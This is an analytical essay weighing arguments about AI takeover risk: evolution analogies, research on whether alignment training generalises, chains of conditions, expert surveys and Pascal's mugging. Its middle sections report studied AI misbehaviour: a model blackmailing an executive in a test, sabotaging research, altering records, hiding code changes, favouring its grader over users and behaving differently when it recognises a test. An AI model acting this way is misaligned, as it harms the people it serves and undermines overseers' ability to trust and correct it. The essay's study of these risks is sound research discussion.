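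But nobody rewards people for caring about their genetic fitness, and their desires are well established by the time they learn about it in a biology class. Developers can reward an AI for acting honestly while it is still learning what honesty is. The human case therefore shows that knowing about a goal isn't enough to make someone care about it, but leaves open whether knowledge combined with the right training would be enough.

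*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also summarises a more hopeful argument, from Pope and Beren Millidge, that good aims may generalise further than skills do. It is usually easier to say what you want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to engineer a plague can still firmly oppose doing so. An AI that picked up that attitude could apply it to weapons nobody has invented yet. The argument works well for an AI that already has the attitude, but the worry about inner misalignment is that the AI may not have it.

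### A designer who went away for 100,000 years

The review agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor match for AI training, and offers a different story in which a minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them brains that learn, a dislike of injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes from the sofa.

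In this version, Ev stands for the developers and a human lifetime stands for AI training, so Pope's point about fresh training runs no longer counts against the analogy. Ev chose the rewards sensibly and tested them, but the results still surprised her because she hadn't foreseen that people would invent new things to want. An AI that could make its own discoveries and build on them might change its circumstances in the same way.

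Unlike Ev, who left, developers can test a model before release, monitor it in use and retrain it when something goes wrong. Even Soares concedes that people who can foresee problems and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection did, though he found none of the 2022 proposals promising. The review also takes supervision seriously, but it gives less weight to tests before release, because an AI that keeps learning for years may, like people, develop goals that no earlier test could have revealed.

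Barnett and colleagues think correction is already working. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. They also doubt that engineers will get only one try, because they expect AI to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. This is a good answer if failures at that stage are visible, but they may not be if an AI strong enough to resist correction is also clever enough to wait before resisting.

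Failures may be getting harder to see. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers have relied on that written reasoning to see what a model is doing. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on ways to examine a model's internal activity instead. Evolution has no equivalent, and if this works, it will be one of the largest differences between developers and Ev.

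### Does good behaviour carry over?

Researchers can now train a model in one kind of situation and test it in another, so they no longer have to settle these questions by analogy with the human taste for ice cream. The most useful experiments so far followed the blackmail test of 2025, in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 behaved so badly and what would stop it.

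They concluded that the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hadn't prepared Claude to act on its own with tools such as an email account. Claude seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. It misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is roughly the failure Soares describes, on a small scale. Claude's good behaviour held in the kinds of situations where Anthropic had taught it, but weakened when Claude got a new kind of job.

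The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethics | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
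| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked surprisingly well. In them, the AI isn't tempted to do anything and only helps a person think through a hard choice, yet they were as effective as 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour was 19%.

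Training on imitations of the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of audits, which was a worse drawback than the cost of the training. The same thing happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such imitations and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

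In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of them written to target blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round was meant to make the model less harmful, so it doesn't show whether good aims would survive long training on something unrelated, such as winning contracts or breaking into networks.

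Our ancestors were never given reasons for the behavior that natural selection favored, so human evolution is no evidence of what happens when training includes reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons helps a lot, which is the best evidence so far that the comparison with evolution makes AI training look worse than it is. But they worked on Anthropic's own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

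Other results are less encouraging. In Anthropic's original study, *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real, so low rates of misbehaviour may partly reflect models recognising tests. In 2026, after making good progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic reported new kinds of misconduct in simulated jobs, such as altering records and hiding a code change. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is intended to give a model the right aims, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

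Lindsey's judgment and the results from May are compatible. Some methods carry over well to some tests, but developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will. OpenAI's o3, which came to favour its grader over its users during training, resembles the sweet tooth more closely than any of these cases.

### What evolution can still add

Examples like these show, without any appeal to human evolution, that training can produce an aim the trainers didn't intend. AI experiments are also better evidence of how often this happens. Researchers can repeat them, change one thing at a time and compare the results, while human evolution happened once and nobody supervised it.

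Evolution is still useful only as an example of a leap in capability, in which desires that formed when a creature could do very little remained when its descendants could do a great deal. No experiment on current models can reproduce that leap for superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried about later ones. These views are consistent, but together they make the worry hard to test. Barnett and colleagues complain that a theory with predictions only about superintelligence can't be proved wrong until it is too late.

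Soares admitted in 2022 that his view had this "inconvenient property". He also said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he didn't say which ones. Since then, models have gone from answering questions to doing more than a day's skilled work on their own, and their good behaviour hasn't suddenly collapsed. That should be some evidence against the sudden version of his argument, but it is much weaker evidence against a gradual version, in which each new kind of work brings failures that the earlier training didn't prevent, as happened when Claude went from chatting to handling someone's email.

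## How remote a takeover is: chains of conditions and expert estimates

No one can work out how likely an AI takeover is from gorillas or human evolution. People who want a probability usually list the steps a takeover would need and estimate how likely each one is, or ask experts for an overall figure. Sceptics tend to prefer the list, because a long one makes a takeover look remote.

### A chain of ifs

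In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote out what would have to happen before AI became a serious problem. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes the passage in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a column from March 2017. It contains five conditions:

1. People build AI equal to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
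4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded, "The risk, while not impossible, is improbable." Shermer adds that the disaster would not happen if any one of the conditions failed.

Winfield gave no numbers. If the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens has no bearing on the others, the chance of them all happening is the chance of each multiplied together:

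| Chance of each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 53% |

If a takeover requires six steps, its probability is about 2% when each step is 50% likely and about one in four when each is 80% likely. The number of steps therefore can't show that a takeover is improbable without an estimate of how likely each step is.

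The number of steps also depends on who writes the list. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vernor Vinge's forecast of a world transformed by AI into three steps, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two steps to get from powerful AI to the destruction of humanity. Anyone who gives every step a 50% chance will judge the same danger much less likely when it is divided into more steps. To avoid this, they have to give smaller steps higher chances. If they split a 50% step into two equally likely parts, they should give each part about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5.

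Winfield (2014) also thinks that detail can mislead in the other direction. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, he asks readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within a century, and then to imagine hearing a series of nightmare scenarios about its misuse. By the end they would want to ban the research, even though nobody had given them a reason to expect the invention.

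He is right about the psychology. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, 0.47% on average against 0.14%, although the second event can't happen without the first. A detailed story of how AI seizes power could likewise seem more likely than it is, which is a reason to doubt that particular story. But AI taking over by some route is more likely than its taking over by any particular one.

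### When one step makes the next more likely

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each, which gave him about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. The bigger problem is that the stages weren't independent. A candidate who gets through the first three probably has something that voters like, which will probably help in the next three.

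The steps to a takeover could depend on one another too. Suppose AI's aims will turn out to be either very hard to control or fairly easy, and that both are equally likely. In the hard case each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in the easy case each has a 10% chance. Anyone who looks at a single step will correctly put it at 50%. But the chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times the 1.6% that six independent steps would give.

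Winfield's conditions seem to depend on one another in this way. An AI that had made itself superintelligent would be unusually hard to unplug, so the last condition is much more likely once the third is met. Dependence can also lower the total. If an early step caused a frightening accident, people might take precautions that made the later steps less likely.

### More than one route

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of conditions gives the chance of one route to the outcome. Winfield's route requires an AI that understands and improves itself, but people could build a superintelligence without help from such an AI. A takeover might also involve many AI systems, none of them superintelligent. The total chance of a takeover includes the chances of these other routes, with any overlap counted only once.

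Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds alternatives into the chain itself. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, lists six conditions for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. One concerns knowledge. The AI must already know what it needs to know, *or* find it out quickly. If there is a 50% chance that it already knows, and otherwise a 50% chance that it finds out in time, this step has a chance of

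0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

Luuk thinks the chain is weakest where the AI has to invent new physical technology. In his simulations, an agent makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses but can't make a test go faster. An agent that always picked the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

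That is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI invents a superweapon over a weekend. But it depends on intelligence not shortening tests, and a clever agent might design quicker ones or run many at once. Luuk also accepts that the obstacle is much smaller when everything the AI needs is digital. His conditions are for a fast catastrophe, so a takeover that took ten years could succeed without meeting most of them.

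### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith avoided the problem of dependent steps by estimating each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. With numbers of that kind, multiplication is correct whether or not the steps are independent. His 2021 figures, for an existential catastrophe by 2070, were these:

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
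| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such AI safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making a version that merely looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage (say, over a trillion dollars) | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

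The product is about 5%, but small changes to the inputs can double it. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would bring it to nearly 12%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Rapid progress in AI has a limited effect on the total. Someone impressed by the models of 2026 might raise the probability of the first premise from 65% to 95%, but if the other probabilities stayed the same, the total would only reach 7.5%. The later premises, about what goals AI will have and whether people can stop it, matter more.

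Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". Among the researchers who reviewed his report, Nate Soares put the chance at 77% or more, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Writing an argument out in steps can help people find where they disagree, but it did little to bring these reviewers closer, even though they had all read the same six premises.

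### What the survey of AI researchers asked

The largest survey of specialists is by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those they contacted. Different respondents got different versions of the question about disaster:

- Asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a median of 5%.
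- Asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, they gave a median of 10%.
- Asked about AI advances causing it within 100 years, they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

The second version describes only one way AI could cause the outcome in the first, so its answer should have been lower, but it was twice as high. Perhaps mentioning loss of control gave respondents a specific picture of what could go wrong, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1982.

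The same researchers were even less consistent about dates. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, though the two questions describe nearly the same achievement.

A median also doesn't show how much people differ. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to this survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while many others gave it very little chance.

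The low response rate is a weakness because people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer, though it isn't obvious whether they would be more worried than the rest. More seriously, knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. The survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but it does little to establish that the true chance is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. Its respondents also answered before anyone had seen the models of 2025 and 2026.

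### Forecasters who wouldn't budge

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on surveys by making people argue. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly experts on particular dangers. They estimated risks to humanity, exchanged reasons in teams and could revise their answers, with prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The table sets their medians beside the survey's:

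| Who | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same, because people can't control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Superforecasters have earned some trust, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting whether humanity will survive a century. The experts know the subject better, but people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

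Both groups were answering about extinction, so their estimates for takeover could reasonably have been higher.

In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and paid them to spend about eight weeks trying to understand one another. The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

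The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. For a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently weren't confident that AI would turn out well. They expected the danger to take much longer to develop.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median was about 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events for scale, the median was about one in 15 million. Asking for percentages may push people towards whole numbers such as 1% or 5%, while listing very rare events may push them towards tiny probabilities. Neither format shows what people really think, and many of them probably had no definite number in mind.

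CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of the chance that everyone dies within a decade. The number sounds close to Carlsmith's updated figure, but Hubinger's claim is far more alarming because Carlsmith was estimating the chance that people lose power by 2070.

### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones. They then paired each optimist with each pessimist and looked for the premises on which they disagreed.

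Koçak and colleagues separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was settled. About 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up nearly 39% of the premises that people used. They found, for instance, that Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but differ over whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

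The pessimists' arguments were slightly longer, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for the optimists. This doesn't necessarily make their conclusions less likely, because a premise often isn't another condition in the chain that has to be met. Three separate reasons for thinking AI will be hard to control, for example, make that step more likely.

Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the reasons they give in conversation may not be why they hold their views. Human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found nothing invented, but they checked only the summaries, not how the software classified the conflicts. Still, the main finding fits the institute's experience. Research can sometimes settle a dispute about causes, but no experiment could help if the two sides mostly disagreed about values. Whether people can recover from a failure to control superintelligence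 is a question about causes, but nobody can safely test it.

### Low risk now, and why it is low

Someone can think takeover is quite likely this century and very unlikely this year. The best evidence about the present risk comes from developers' assessments and from outsiders who check them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low. Its reasons include that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what did go wrong. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous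 rating for this risk was "very low", so the company's estimate had gone up.

METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review was fairly light, and was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

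The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. A three-year-old can't drive off in the family car because her feet don't reach the pedals, but her parents can't rely on that when she is fifteen. Similarly, if the risk is low mainly because models have limited abilities, the rating becomes less reassuring with each more capable model, unless safeguards and training improve as fast.

The margin appears to be shrinking. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development.

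Even a small yearly risk can become a large one over decades. If the chance of a takeover were 0.1% every year, the chance over 50 years would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%,

and at 1% a year it would be about 39%. The real yearly risk won't stay constant. It could rise as AI becomes more capable, or fall if people learn to control it. Still, a company that calls today's risk low and a researcher who puts the risk by 2070 at 10% may not disagree about anything.

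### How thin the evidence is

Some sceptics think there is too little evidence for these probabilities to be worth stating. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that, as of November 2025, AI had shown no sustained self-improvement, no independent strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. He concludes that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

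How much more sceptical people should become depends on what they expected to see by then. Someone who gave takeover a 10% chance but expected it around 2070 would hardly have expected such signs by 2025. If the chance of seeing none was 90% with a takeover coming and 97% without one, their estimate should fall only to about 9.3%. For someone who expected a takeover by 2027, the chance of seeing no signs if one was coming might have been just 40%, and their estimate should fall to about 4.4%. This is therefore a good argument against very early dates, and El Louadi claims little more than that.

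One of his supporting figures is weaker. He notes that AI companies' research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

His list of missing signs is also out of date. AI now does a substantial part of the research at Anthropic, though people still direct it, and Claude Mythos 5 has attacked real outsiders during a test. Neither is close to a takeover, but he could no longer write that there are no such signs.

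Shermer argues more broadly that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". That was bound to be true of predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a success. Past false alarms are a fair reason to ask for good evidence, but they can't show that the rate will stay at zero.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, agrees that the evidence is thin but draws a less comforting conclusion. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. Thin evidence undermines a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 95%, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk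 even for the coming months.

### Is takeover as unlikely as dolphin rule?

Nobody has surveyed experts on the chance that dolphins will rule by 2050, but one in a billion seems generous. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is nearly four million times as large. Thorstad's one in five million, among the lowest published figures, is still 200 times as large. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% gives only an upper limit, so his actual figure could be as low as the one for dolphins.

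People are bad at telling very small chances apart, and someone who answers 0.01% may simply mean "no". But there is good reason to put the dolphins' number that low, because anyone can check what stops them. They have flippers, they live where fire won't burn, and they have time for about two generations. Anyone who gives AI takeover a similar number would have to name an equally solid obstacle. The obstacle METR relied on most was the limited ability of today's models, and AI companies are spending enormous sums to remove it.

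## Whether a small chance of catastrophe can be set aside

If the sceptics are right that an AI takeover is unlikely, whether it is reasonable to ignore the risk depends on how small the chance is, how bad the outcome would be, and whether people could do anything about it. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions, though doing so as a formal policy in risk management is controversial.

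### Multiplying chances by stakes

The usual way to combine a chance with what is at stake is to calculate an expected value. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. A raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of

0.1 × $50 + 0.9 × $0 = $5,

so it is a good buy at $3 and a bad one at $8. Expected utility theory works the same way but lets each extra dollar count for less than the last. It is the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), although unlimited values and imprecise probabilities cause it trouble.

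If the probability of a catastrophe is multiplied by the number of people it would kill, even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The harm from a takeover that left everyone alive is harder to quantify.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes as a rule of thumb that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents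 a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

The rule is sensible, but it sets no obvious lower limit on the probabilities that warrant action. NASA's target amounts to an expected loss of 0.00007 lives per launch. A catastrophe that would kill eight billion people has the same expected loss if its probability is about one in 114 trillion. Hardly anyone thinks governments should act on chances that small.

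### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this difficulty in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a few symbols can express a number far larger than the count of atoms in the universe, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than a listener can reasonably lower the probability. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

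*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one. He always maximises expected value, so he gives up his wallet.

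Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic in Pascal's mugging with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a plague, and that the brewery's vaccine laboratory needs another £2 for its electricity bill. He gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, the £2 a one in a million chance of preventing extinction. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, but ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so buying a pint to raise the £2 saves ten lives in expectation. Everything else he does also has some tiny chance of preventing or causing extinction. Even when choosing a supermarket, he has to consider whether he might crash into a diplomat on the way and ruin a peace treaty.

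People who call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging mean that it relies on the same trick of using an enormous payoff to make up for a negligible chance.

### What philosophers do about tiny chances

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and the idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It avoids Pascal's mugging, but its results depend on whether people consider risks separately or together. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000, and crossing a road without looking carries an eight in a million risk of serious injury. A person who applies the rule to each crossing never looks, and if they cross one road a day for 70 years, they have nearly a one in five chance of serious injury.

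Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, describe a more careful version of the rule that small chances can be ignored, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range. Even under this rule, a chance of saving more people than there are atoms in the universe is no better than a chance of saving one person, if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either brings back the verdicts it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

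Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low chances that are well established, as in a fair lottery, from low estimates that mostly reflect ignorance. Rounding the latter down to zero seems much more defensible. An astronomer who calculates a one in a million chance of an impact relies on measurements, whereas Pascal made up his figure for the mugger on the spot.

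Another response is to accept that a tiny chance of something enormous can be worth more than a certain good, a view that both critics and defenders call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who could either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. Wilkinson argues that the donor should be willing to prefer the research, however small the chance.

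Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small chances are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the case against fanaticism and suggest that people may dismiss a 1% risk of disaster just because it feels like zero.

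Beckstead and Thomas explain why there is no comfortable position between the two responses. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. Taking every swap is reckless, but stopping at any point means turning down ten times as many years to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

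Refusing to swap beyond some point has odd consequences too. One reason to refuse is that value has an upper limit, so more happy years eventually add almost nothing. But then the importance of helping a billion poor people could depend on how well life had gone in other galaxies. Accepting every swap, as Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation*, would require people to spend their lives chasing tiny chances of infinite value. Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position, which a forum summary of his work calls permissivism, under which people may pursue such chances but don't have to.

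Philosophers are unlikely to settle this soon, but the AI debate can proceed without a settled answer, because the theories give different results only when probabilities are very small.

### Where the risk from AI falls on the scale

Runs of coin flips give a feel for the sizes involved:

| Chance | About as likely as | An event with roughly this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 heads in a row | Visiting a library on the one day of the week it gives away ice cream |
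| 1% | 7 heads in a row | A random person having red hair |
| One in a million | 20 heads in a row | A planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth within a century |
| One in 10 quadrillion | 53 heads in a row | Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise |
| One in a sextillion | 70 heads in a row | The devil's last ticket working |

The ice cream and red hair examples come from *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, by the blogger Ozy Brennan. Brennan asked people working in AI safety how likely humans were to go extinct within ten years. They gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and occasionally 99%, and nobody said one in a sextillion. Brennan thinks most of these numbers are too high and would say perhaps 1%, but points out that people constantly reason about 1% and 10% chances. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI is about the chance of getting eight heads in a row, which is unlikely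 but far more likely than the mugger's claim.

People also guard against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally as a result, but pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Asteroids are a better example, because with tens of millions of flights a year, a one in a million risk on each would mean dozens of crashes. The chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century for the whole Earth, and few people object to paying astronomers to watch for one.

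*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay by a critic of the worry about AI, objects to treating 1% as the lowest reasonable estimate of the risk. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 40 coins all land heads is below one in a trillion. The essay adds that past industrial revolutions all slowed down long before producing anything like superintelligence, and concludes that a person may reasonably put the risk near zero.

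The essay is right that no rule guarantees a 1% chance to every frightening story. But coins give tiny probabilities because everyone knows how they work and that one flip doesn't affect the next. An estimate for AI also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose someone has an argument that puts takeover at one in a trillion, thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument fails, and would put takeover at 10% if it did. Their overall estimate should be about

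0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1%,

a billion times higher than the argument alone suggests. The essay rejects this kind of move, on the grounds that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces evidence against it. That would be a stronger reply if the pattern were as well supported as the behaviour of coins.

### The size of the risk and the chance of changing it

A high probability of disaster doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. In an online parable from April 2026, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for a wallet. The risk of hell is 50%, but handing over the wallet would still be foolish because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

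The relevant probability is the chance that an effort prevents a disaster, which can be large enough to matter even when the risk is small. If a danger has a probability of 0.1% and a cheap repair would halve it, the repair has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

That chance also depends on who is deciding. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a programme that employs 10,000 people and lowers the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. These numbers are invented, and the table divides the benefit equally among the people or dollars involved:

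| Who decides | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| The government | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| One of the 10,000 staff | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| A donor who gives $5,000 | 1 in 200 million | 40 |

The government's decision is nothing like a Pascal's mugging, but a single donor's chance of making a difference is small enough that some people would round it down to zero. A reader who works in AI safety made this objection in a comment on Brennan's essay. But if every donor and employee rounds down, the programme never happens, even though they would all agree that it should. Voters face the same problem, since one vote in an election with ten million voters has at best about a one in a million chance of deciding it. The comparison is imperfect because voting also helps keep democracy going.

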